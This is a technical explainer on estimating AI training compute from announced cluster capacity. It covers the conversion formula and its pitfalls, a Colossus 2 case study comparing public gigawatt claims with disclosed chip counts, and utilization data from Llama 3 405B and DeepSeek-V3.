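# Converting announced AI cluster capacity into projected training-run FLOP

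## How a cluster's size becomes a training-compute figure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Developers train the largest models on clusters of many thousands of specialized chips. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, so people who forecast AI progress want to know how much compute the next clusters will make available to a single model. Companies announce the size of those clusters in chips or in gigawatts of electrical power, and converting these figures to FLOP takes a short calculation and several assumptions.

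The calculation is needed because developers mostly do not publish their training compute. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases of openly available language models. Two releases met its criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run, and two met its criterion for disclosing how long development took. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail on method or training stage to qualify. Closed developers are no better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found training compute among the topics on which they disclose least. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the 2024 edition but gave no figure in 2025.

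Data centers are much harder to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds them through satellite images of cooling equipment, permits for backup generators and company statements, and its *Methodology* explains the procedure in detail. One of its counts covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The inputs to the calculation are therefore often public even when the result is not.

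### The formula and its factors

There are two ways to estimate a finished model's training compute. If the model's size and the amount of training data are known, one can count the operations, which for a standard language model total about 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of tokens (the pieces of text) it trains on. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, treats this as the preferred method where the details exist. A cluster still under construction has no model yet, so only the second method, based on hardware, is available. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the formula as training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate.

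ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, makes a simple case. Its developer reported about 2,500 V100-days, that is, 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. With a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s per chip, an assumed utilization of 30% and 86,400 seconds in a day, Epoch AI gets 8.1e21 FLOP. Because the developer had reported chip-time for that particular run, nobody had to guess how many chips it occupied or for how long. An announced cluster comes with no such record, and the formula needs more terms:

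**training compute = working chips × peak throughput × MFU × goodput × allocation share × run length**

| Factor | Unit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips | number of chips | Chips in place, powered and usable |
| Peak throughput | FLOP/s per chip | The specification's maximum at a stated precision, without sparsity |
| MFU (model FLOP utilization) | fraction | Useful training FLOP/s divided by peak throughput |
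| Goodput | fraction | Part of the run's elapsed time that yields training progress which the developer keeps |
| Allocation share | fraction of a stated pool | Part of a site, a company's fleet or a country's stock that one run occupies |
| Run length | seconds | Elapsed time from start to end of the training in the total |

Announced chip counts can be ambiguous because Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors. A GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 B200s. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s. Counting them as superchips would double the estimated number of processors.

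Peak throughput depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's H100 peaks at 9.89e14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.979e15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheets usually list figures twice as high, which apply only with sparsity, a mode that skips zeros and has little use in training.

No large run comes near the peak, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some work does not divide evenly among them. MFU, which Epoch AI puts at 30–50% for typical large runs, accounts for this loss. The "useful" operations in the definition of MFU exclude some that chips perform. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, from the documentation of an open-source training library, counts only the operations of one forward and one backward pass through the model, not any extra work an implementation adds. Goodput separately accounts for the hours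 when a cluster is idle after a failure or repeats work done since its last saved state.

Anyone reporting the total also has to specify which stages of training it includes. Pretraining, in which a language model learns from a large body of text, usually comes first, and developers then adjust the model with further training. If the run length covers only pretraining, the total leaves out the compute used in that further training.

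### From gigawatts to chips

When a company announces power instead of chips, the chip count needs a calculation of its own. IT power is what the computing equipment uses. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and the ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The steps are:

**IT power = facility power ÷ PUE**

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × other IT overhead)**

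An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip including processors, memory and networking, which is 1.82 times the chip's rated power. Epoch AI adds a factor of 1.14 for IT equipment outside the AI servers, bringing the total to about 1,450 watts per chip. It assumes a full-load PUE of 1.2 at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. One gigawatt of facility power therefore supports about 573,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.2 and 491,000 at 1.4. Dividing a gigawatt by 700 watts would give 1.43 million, about 2.5 to 2.9 times as many. Newer chips have different ratings and overheads, and an estimate for a real site needs that site's own figures.

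A "one-gigawatt data center" may also mean one gigawatt of IT power, in which case the same arithmetic gives 688,000 H100s. Published PUE values also differ. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page for GPU clusters cites an average of 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023, which is lower than either value above because average PUE describes energy use over a period, while peak PUE describes capacity on the hottest days. Peak PUE is the right value for an announced gigawatt, which is a capacity. The chip count should also be derived from capacity rather than from the electricity a site actually consumes, which Epoch AI puts at 60–80% of capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. A forecaster who started from consumption and then applied goodput would deduct some of the idle time twice.

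Clusters contain many types of chip, so analysts often restate their size in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak throughput. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a site's 8-bit peak by the H100's, which is 1.979e15 operations per second. Multiplying the H100e count by the H100's 16-bit peak gives the site's correct 16-bit total only if its chips, like the H100, have twice the peak throughput at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit.

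### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a site with 100,000 working H100s and trains in 16-bit precision. The run uses 80% of the site's GPUs for 90 days, with 35% MFU while it is running and 95% goodput.

- 100,000 chips × 9.89e14 FLOP/s = 9.89e19 FLOP/s at peak
- × 0.35 MFU = 3.46e19 FLOP/s of useful work
- × 0.95 goodput = 3.29e19 FLOP/s averaged over elapsed time
- × 0.80 allocation share = 2.63e19 FLOP/s for this run
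- × 7,776,000 seconds (90 days) = 2.05e26 FLOP

The projected training compute is about 2e26 FLOP. A site of this kind would need roughly 145 megawatts of IT power, or 174 to 203 megawatts for the whole facility.

### Where the conversion goes wrong

The most common mistake is to mix precisions. If a forecaster uses the 8-bit peak in the example but keeps the 35% MFU, the total doubles to 4.1e26 FLOP even though the cluster is the same. An MFU is only meaningful relative to the peak used to calculate it. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. That was 16-bit training, and the same run reached only 19–22% of the chips' 8-bit peak.

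*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) appears to make this mistake when estimating how many chips Brazil or Mexico would need to train a model. It applies the same MFU, 55.2%, to the H100's 8-bit peak of 2e15 FLOP/s and the older A100's 16-bit peak of 3.12e14 FLOP/s. That implies 1.1e15 useful FLOP/s from each H100, which is more than the chip's 16-bit peak. The 55.2% rests on estimates compiled in 2022. If it came from 16-bit runs, the smallest H100 cluster in the study would need about 700 chips instead of 350.

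A calculation can use the 8-bit peak for a run that uses 8-bit numbers, as long as the MFU is also measured against that peak. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. But the resulting total is in 8-bit operations, and Epoch AI's model database doesn't adjust for precision, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Comparing two totals therefore requires knowing the precision convention used for each.

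The calculation can count downtime twice, depending on how MFU was measured. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) divides the tokens in a single training step by the seconds the step took, then compares that speed with the chips' theoretical maximum. This leaves out stoppages, so goodput has to be applied separately. The other method divides the useful FLOP of a whole run by what its chips could have done at peak over the whole elapsed time, including downtime. For the invented run this gives 33.25% (35% × 95%), which already includes goodput. Multiplying by 95% again would lower the total to 1.94e26.

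A 5% error hardly matters here, but at 70% goodput the error would be 30%. Google, whose researchers introduced MFU in a paper on the PaLM language model, defines it as observed throughput divided by theoretical maximum throughput. That definition doesn't specify a measurement period, so a source's MFU figure could cover a minute or three months.

Allocation shares cause larger errors, because a source can easily quote a percentage without saying whether it refers to the site or the developer's whole fleet. Suppose the developer in the example has a fleet of 500,000 H100s. The run's 80,000 chips are 80% of the site and 16% of the fleet. Applying 16% to the site makes the run look a fifth of its actual size, while applying 80% to the fleet makes it look five times too large.

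Published figures for compute shares are measured against different totals. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users combined. In a separate comparison of OpenAI with the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of each company's spending on research and development compute. Neither finding gives a share of a single site's compute. Developers rent capacity from cloud companies on secret terms, so people outside the companies often don't know who uses a site, let alone how much of it.

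### Ratios and logarithms

The table below shows the effect of changing one factor of the example while holding the others fixed. The last column is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new total to the old.

| Change | New total (FLOP) | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips: 100,000 to 90,000 | 1.84e26 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Peak: 16-bit to 8-bit, still at 35% MFU | 4.09e26 | 2.00 | +0.30 |
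| MFU: 35% to 50% | 2.92e26 | 1.43 | +0.15 |
| Goodput: 95% to 85% | 1.83e26 | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| Allocation share: 80% to 40% | 1.02e26 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Run length: 90 to 270 days | 6.14e26 | 3.00 | +0.48 |

The factors multiply, so changing one changes the total by the same ratio, whatever the cluster's size. People may argue at length over whether MFU will be 35% or 40%, which changes the total by a factor of only 1.14, but not discuss whether a run will last three months or nine, which changes it by a factor of three.

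Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to separate each factor's contribution when two estimates differ in several factors at once. If a second forecaster starts with the same 100,000 chips but assumes 40% MFU, a 100% share and 180 days, the result is 5.84e26 FLOP, 2.86 times the first figure. Doubling the run length adds 2.05e26 FLOP if it is done before the other changes and 2.92e26 if it is done after them, so its contribution in plain FLOP depends on the order. In base-10 logarithms, it contributes 0.30 of the total gap of 0.46 in either order, or about two thirds. The share contributes 21% and MFU the remaining 13%. Epoch AI has divided the historical growth of training compute among underlying trends, such as hardware quantity and chip speed, in a similar way.

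The direction of each change also matters. A forecaster who halves the share and doubles the run length still gets the original 2e26, so two published totals can agree simply because the differences in their assumptions cancel out.

### Capacity estimates and forecasts

A capacity estimate is the amount of compute a cluster could put into a training run, while a forecast is the amount its developer is expected to use. The invented site could train a model with 2.6e26 FLOP if every chip worked on one run for 90 days, and that estimate holds even if the developer spends the whole period serving customers. Forecasting a 2e26 FLOP run requires grounds for expecting the developer to commit 80% of the site to a single run for 90 days.

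A forecast of the largest training run can differ widely from the capacity of the largest planned site without either figure being wrong. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projected from past growth that the largest run two years ahead would need about 2.5 million H100e, and estimated that one planned Microsoft site would have twice that capacity. It also said it was far from clear that companies would keep each run to a single site. Training across several sites would let developers use spare power wherever they had it, so a forecast could also exceed the capacity of the largest site.

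Construction plans change too. Crusoe, a data-center builder, cut its plans for a campus in Goodnight, Texas, from seven buildings to as few as three or four. A capacity estimate for the seven-building plan can be calculated correctly even if the full campus is never built, but a forecast has to account for the chance that it won't be.

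## Colossus 2: from announced gigawatts to working chips

The formula starts with the number of working chips, which can be far smaller than an announcement suggests. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is an unusually well documented example. It belongs to xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and xAI became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. On 17 January 2026, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reproduced the post and linked the gigawatt to 550,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, a news report from the same week, described those 550,000 chips as still planned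 and reported that the site runs on seven gas turbines of 35 megawatts each, or 245 megawatts in total.

Two days after Musk's post, researchers at Epoch AI replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. According to Tom's Hardware, they estimated its cooling capacity at about 350 megawatts and expected the site to reach one gigawatt in May.

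SpaceX later gave chip counts in the prospectus for its stock offering. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page that tracks the site, quotes them and matches each stage of the build to satellite images:

| Date | Chips | Server power | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
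| First quarter of 2027 (projected) | about 720,000 | about 1,340 MW | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

Server power counts only the AI servers, not other IT equipment. The chip count and server power in the last row follow from Epoch AI's other two figures if xAI keeps using the same kind of chip.

On 13 January, four days before Musk's post, the site had 110,000 chips. A forecaster who read the announcement as 550,000 working chips would have overstated the hardware by a factor of five, or 0.70 in base-10 logarithms. That error is larger than the effect of any change to the invented example in the previous section, including tripling the length of the run.

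### What the gigawatt could have meant

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts xAI's older Memphis site at 340 megawatts of IT power. Adding that to the 239 megawatts at Colossus 2 gives 579 megawatts, which doesn't close the gap.

The chips might also have been installed but running below their rated power, as servers usually do. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, measured the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server during training at Brookhaven National Laboratory and combined the results with published data from larger clusters. Even demanding workloads averaged no more than 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts. If Blackwell servers draw a similar share of their rated power, 550,000 chips would still need about 770 megawatts, more than twice the cooling capacity that Epoch AI saw.

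A prospectus is a better source than a post on X because a company is legally liable for false statements in it. SpaceX's June 2026 *S-1/A* states that the company's two Memphis data centers "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". Five months earlier, Musk's post had attributed a gigawatt to just one of them. SpaceX still claims it was the first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but it defines "gigawatt-scale" as infrastructure designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more, and a half-finished site can meet that definition.

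An announced gigawatt figure may also refer to generating capacity. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, estimated that Colossus 2 had about 1.3 gigawatts of on-site generation in mid-May 2026. The turbines have to power the cooling as well as the computers, so at a PUE of 1.4 they could support about 930 megawatts of IT equipment, or less if the operator keeps some turbines in reserve.

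The upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts did not happen in April. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still lists the site at 946 megawatts of IT power. That is about 1,320 megawatts of facility power at a PUE of 1.4, so the site was short of Musk's April figure even if he meant facility power.

### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Epoch AI prefers to start from the type and number of chips and calculate power from them, the reverse of the previous section's calculation. Its IT power figures for Colossus 2 up to June 2026 are exactly SpaceX's server power figures multiplied by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. They therefore rest mainly on the company's own disclosure, and Epoch AI uses satellite images to date the stages and check the totals.

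Most companies don't publish chip counts, and Epoch AI then works from the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit in a satellite image, counts the units and measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these into a cooling capacity per unit. The next step is:

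**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead exists because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, gave an estimated capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

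Air-quality permits also help in estimating a data center's power capacity. Data centers usually need them for their diesel backup generators and any gas turbines, and the applications often list the size of each machine. Some of the largest sites have far less backup power than they use at their peak, so estimates based on backup generators can be too low.

To convert IT power into computing capacity, Epoch AI needs to know which chips a site uses. If they haven't been disclosed, it infers them from the owner's chip purchases, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use. It therefore assumes that a Google site opening in early 2026 uses a mix of the two latest TPUs, Google's own AI chips. An error in the assumed mix affects the H100e figure even if the power estimate is right.

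Based on the specifications alone, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of the same data, so this range probably understates the error at a new site. Epoch AI says that 80% of its IT power estimates overall fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model's results also depend heavily on identifying the type of cooling correctly. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was implausible for its size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to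 read the images. Outsiders would therefore have trouble checking such judgments.

The method has worked well at Colossus 2. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that makes its own estimates from satellite images, counted 119 chillers on 22 August 2025. It put their capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 chips. SpaceX's prospectus later gave 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts for the first cluster. Applying a 1.4-fold margin of error to the January estimate gives a range of 171 to 335 megawatts of IT power, so estimation error can't explain Musk's gigawatt figure either.

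The June figure is less certain. SpaceX described the last 220,000 chips as the "next phase of expansion", and Epoch AI concluded from the cooling and power equipment that the expansion had gone ahead, though that equipment doesn't prove that the racks are full. The cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power equipment about 900, both a little under Epoch AI's estimate of 946.

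The prospectus's combined figure of "approximately 1.0 gigawatt" allows a rough check. If Colossus 1's 340 megawatts of IT power correspond to about 300 megawatts of servers, about 700 megawatts remain for Colossus 2. That would be around 370,000 chips at the start of June, well above the 220,000 in the first two clusters. This suggests that much of the expansion was running by then, but the combined figure is too rounded to determine how much.

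### How many chips fit in a gigawatt

Suppose a GB200 NVL72 rack, with its 72 B200 chips, draws 132 kilowatts. Epoch AI's factors give almost the same figure: 72 chips rated at 1,200 watts each, multiplied by a server overhead of about 1.53. SpaceX's numbers for the first cluster work out to 137 kilowatts per rack. Adding 10% for other IT equipment raises the 132 kilowatts to about 145. Multiplying that by a PUE of 1.35, which SemiAnalysis uses for a typical data center that rents out space, gives about 196.

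Each B200 has an 8-bit peak of 5e15 FLOP/s, which makes it worth 2.53 H100s. One gigawatt then has three quite different meanings:

| "One gigawatt" of | Power per rack | Racks | B200 chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | 132 kW | 7,580 | 545,000 | 1.38 million |
| IT power | 145 kW | 6,900 | 497,000 | 1.25 million |
| Facility power | 196 kW | 5,100 | 367,000 | 0.93 million |

The first row is very close to the 550,000 chips in the January reports, so Musk's gigawatt may have been the server power of all the chips xAI planned to install. That would explain why a site with 110,000 chips was described as having a gigawatt of capacity, though nobody at the company seems to have clarified the figure.

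Dividing 946 megawatts of IT power by 145 kilowatts per rack gives about 6,520 racks, which hold 470,000 chips, or 1.19 million H100e. Epoch AI's figure is 1.11 million, so the conversion comes out 7% too high. Roughly half of the difference arises because Epoch AI allows 14% for other IT equipment and the conversion above allows 10%, and the other half because SpaceX's servers draw slightly more power per chip than the assumed 132 kilowatts per rack implies. Mistaking the 946 megawatts for facility power would give 880,000 H100e, which is 21% too low.

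To estimate the power needs of all AI chips sold, Epoch AI multiplies their rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. As a check on facility power, applying this multiplier to 440,000 chips at 1,200 watts each gives 1,320 megawatts, about the same as 946 megawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.4.

Confusing facility power with IT power can also make a project appear to shrink. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would need 3.3 gigawatts when complete. A year later its ranking listed the same site at 2,263 megawatts. The earlier figure appears to be facility power and the later one IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, this difference explains a little under half of the drop, and at 1.4 it explains nearly all of it. Epoch AI expects a higher PUE at air-cooled sites like this one, so the plans may have changed much less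 than the published figures.

### FLOP/s per gigawatt by chip generation

Even for the same kind of power, the amount of computing per gigawatt depends on the chips. The H100 and GB200 rows below use Epoch AI's allowance of 14% for other IT equipment. The other rows divide Epoch AI's estimate of a site's compute by its estimate of the site's IT power.

| Chips or site | H100e per gigawatt of IT power | 8-bit peak FLOP/s per gigawatt | Relative to H100 |
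|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 688,000 | 1.36e21 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 1,209,000 | 2.39e21 | 1.8 |
| Colossus 2 (GB200 and GB300) | 1,175,000 | 2.33e21 | 1.7 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon's chips) | 789,000 | 1.56e21 | 1.1 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana (planned for 2028) | about 2,270,000 | about 4.5e21 | about 3.3 |

Converting a new site's gigawatts with H100 figures will therefore underestimate its peak throughput by more than 40% if the site uses GB200s. The GB300, Nvidia's update of the GB200, doesn't improve peak throughput per watt at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI lists the same 8-bit peak for both chips, and SpaceX's second cluster, which uses GB300s, needs 2,000 watts of server power per chip, compared with about 1,910 in its first cluster.

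Ranking sites by power can mislead for the same reason. New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, overtook Colossus 2 as the largest site by power in Epoch AI's November ranking, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. But it has about 818,000 H100e, 26% fewer than Colossus 2.

Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, should raise the ratio again. Epoch AI's projections for Hyperion, which is due in 2028 and will presumably use Rubin or comparable chips, imply a ratio nearly twice that of Colossus 2. This figure is approximate because the compute projection dates from mid-2026 and the power projection from November, and the plans could have changed in between. The gain applies only to 8-bit operations.

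If it holds, though, the choice of chip affects the estimate more than the PUE does. Using GB200 figures for a 2028 site that turns out to have Rubin chips would understate its capacity by almost half, while confusing IT power with facility power at a PUE of 1.35 produces an error of about a third at most.

### Delays

Colossus 2 is late by Musk's schedule, but xAI has built it quickly. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster online in 91 days, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data center. The 91 days can't cover the whole project, because SemiAnalysis dates its start to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought the warehouse, and Epoch AI places the first cluster's opening around 19 October, more than seven months later. That is still fast, since sites in Epoch AI's data take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's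 *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

Epoch AI was also too optimistic at first. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast in November 2025 that Colossus 2 would pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. In January, Epoch AI moved the date to May. At a PUE of 1.4, one gigawatt of facility power corresponds to 714 megawatts of IT power. The site had 490 megawatts of IT power in early April and 946 in mid-June, so the January forecast was about right. The November forecast was two to four months too early, for a site whose first cluster was already running.

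Epoch AI's estimates for other sites have moved in both directions. A table it compiled around June 2026 projected that three sites would each have about a million H100e by mid-November: OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS. In late November, only Abilene, with 1.02 million, was among the five largest sites on Epoch AI's list. The fifth had 637,000, so Prometheus and the Cedar Rapids site must have had less. The June table had put Prometheus at 760,000 in May, so construction delays can't fully explain its shortfall, and Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate of what was already there. A Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma, took fifth place after roughly doubling from 310,000 in May.

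These records are weak evidence of how often companies cancel sites. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of completion, which leaves out many of the announcements most likely to fail. A forecaster who starts from press releases should expect more cancellations than the database shows.

How much a six-month delay matters for a 2027 projection depends on when in the year the site was due. Epoch AI expects the third building at Colossus 2 around 25 February 2027. The planned cooling may not be enough, since it totals about 1,390 megawatts and the projected IT power of 1,531 megawatts would also require mobile coolers. If the building opens in late August instead, a run planned for the whole site in March would have 1.11 million H100e instead of 1.82 million, a reduction of 39%. The loss over all of 2027 would be smaller,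 at 21% of the site's H100e-days, because the first two buildings keep working and the third still contributes for four months.

The effect is larger for sites due late in the year. In the June table, the largest site at the end of 2027 is Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million H100e from 15 November, followed by Google's Goodnight site in Texas, with 2 million from October. Six-month delays would push both into 2028, leaving Colossus 2 as the largest with 1.8 million, about half the projected 3.5 million. The historical trend implies a similar reduction. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate a six-month delay across the industry would make the largest site on any given date 45% smaller than projected.

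A run that waits for its site keeps its full size but finishes later. The delay can still remove it from a 2027 projection, because the run has to finish within the year. Even if Cedar Rapids opens its full capacity on schedule in mid-November 2027, a 90-day run there would not finish until February 2028.

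## Llama 3 405B: utilization and time lost to failures in a documented run

Projecting training FLOP from a site's working chips requires values for MFU and goodput. Meta published an unusually complete record of both for Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter language model released in July 2024. The run is old and its cluster was much smaller than Colossus 2, but few developers have disclosed as much since.

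### What Meta measured

Meta pretrained Llama 3 405B in 16-bit precision on up to 16,384 H100s, with a budget of 3.8e25 FLOP. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists three configurations used at different points in pretraining. One TFLOP/s is 1e12 FLOP/s.

| Chips | Length of each training text (tokens) | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
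| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

The last row belongs to a late stage in which the model learned to handle long documents.

Meta also logged all 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or operator changes, and 419 were unexpected. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and 58.7% of them to GPUs alone. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and only three interruptions required significant work by staff. At 41% MFU and 90% goodput, the chips averaged about 37% of their peak over the whole period.

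The 54 days cover only part of the run, though some later papers treat them as its full length. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, write that Llama 3's pretraining "spans 54 days". But at 400 TFLOP/s each, 16,384 chips would produce only 3.1e25 FLOP in 54 days with no stoppages, and 2.8e25 at 90% goodput. Reaching the run's 3.8e25 FLOP would take about 75 days at that goodput, or longer if Meta used 8,192 chips for part of the time. A forecaster who calibrated on a 54-day run would underestimate total FLOP by 28%.

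### What keeps chips below their peak

Llama 3 405B is too large for one GPU. At 16 bits per parameter, its parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta therefore split each layer's calculations across the eight GPUs of a server, split the stack of layers across 16 such groups, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different data (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). All three methods require GPUs to exchange results, and GPUs do no arithmetic while they wait for data.

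In Meta's cluster, groups of 3,072 GPUs had full bandwidth internally, but the connections between groups could carry only a seventh of the traffic the chips could generate. Meta kept the most frequent exchanges inside a server and sent only those that could tolerate delay across the building. Faster chips spend more of their time waiting unless the network and memory speed up as much. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* calculates an MFU of 49% for the largest model in the first LLaMA family, which Meta trained on 2,048 A100s. Llama 3 used eight times as many chips, and its H100s each have about three times the 16-bit peak of an A100.

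Splitting the layers across groups of chips also creates idle time, known as a pipeline bubble. The groups work like stations on an assembly line. At the start of each training step the last group has nothing to do until the first batch of text reaches it, and at the end the groups run out of work one after another. Meta gives the idle time, relative to the working time, as:

**pipeline bubble = (groups − 1) ÷ (stages per group × batches per step)**

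Meta used 16 groups, and its description of the layer arrangement implies eight stages per group. If each batch is a single text, a step on 16,384 chips has 16 batches per copy of the model, and the bubble is 15 ÷ 128, or 12%. On 8,192 chips there are 64 copies instead of 128, so each gets 32 batches and the bubble is 6%. That difference alone would lower the MFU from 43% to about 41%, which is the drop in the table. Meta also attributes the drop to each copy having less work. Developers can't simply add tokens to each step to fix this, because the number of tokens per step affects how well the model learns.

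Limited memory can also lower the MFU by adding arithmetic. During a step, a chip has to keep intermediate results for later use. If they don't fit, it can discard them and recalculate them. Meta saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid most of this recalculation for texts of 8,192 tokens.

The remaining losses come from uneven work. The last group of GPUs in Llama 3's pipeline also had to calculate the model's output, so it held up the others until Meta gave it one layer fewer. Because all the chips wait for each other at every step, one slow GPU can delay thousands. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster-software company Lablup, cites a study in which slow workers affected 42.5% of training jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours. Most of that waste came from badly divided work, and less from faulty hardware. Llama 3's throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because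 the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

A chip may be unable to reach its advertised peak. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that one large matrix multiplication on a single Nvidia L40S, with no communication between chips, reached 270 of the specified 362 TFLOP/s, or about 75%. A consumer card, the RTX 5060 Ti, reached 108% of its stated peak. The same MFU can therefore reflect quite different engineering on different chips.

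MFU also changes during a run. ByteDance starts its large runs with a simple version of the training code and improves it during training. Wan and colleagues describe two production runs in which MFU rose to 1.25 and 1.58 times its initial value. If a developer quotes the final MFU from a run like these, the average for the whole run will be lower.

### DeepSeek-V3 and 8-bit training

Llama 3's figures are for 16-bit training. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2024, is the best-documented large model trained mostly with 8-bit numbers. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak throughput in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but slower connections between chips.

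The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining. The utilization follows from these figures:

- 6 × 37e9 parameters × 14.8e12 tokens = 3.29e24 FLOP
- 2.664e6 GPU-hours × 3,600 = 9.59e9 GPU-seconds
- 3.29e24 ÷ 9.59e9 = 3.43e14 FLOP/s, or 343 TFLOP/s per chip

This is 35% of the 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 17% of the 8-bit peak of 1,979.

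The GPU-hours probably exclude downtime. They equal exactly 14.8 times DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so the company may have calculated them from the training speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper about the hardware, reports a measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, so the reported total leaves almost no time for failures. The 35% is best read as the MFU while the cluster was training, which still has to be multiplied by goodput.

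DeepSeek's own MFU values are higher because DeepSeek counts computation differently. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones in the text. These comparisons cover half of all possible pairs of tokens, but some software counts every pair.

| Operations counted | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
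|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 343 | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| Parameters and attention to earlier tokens | 385 | 38.9% | 19.5% |
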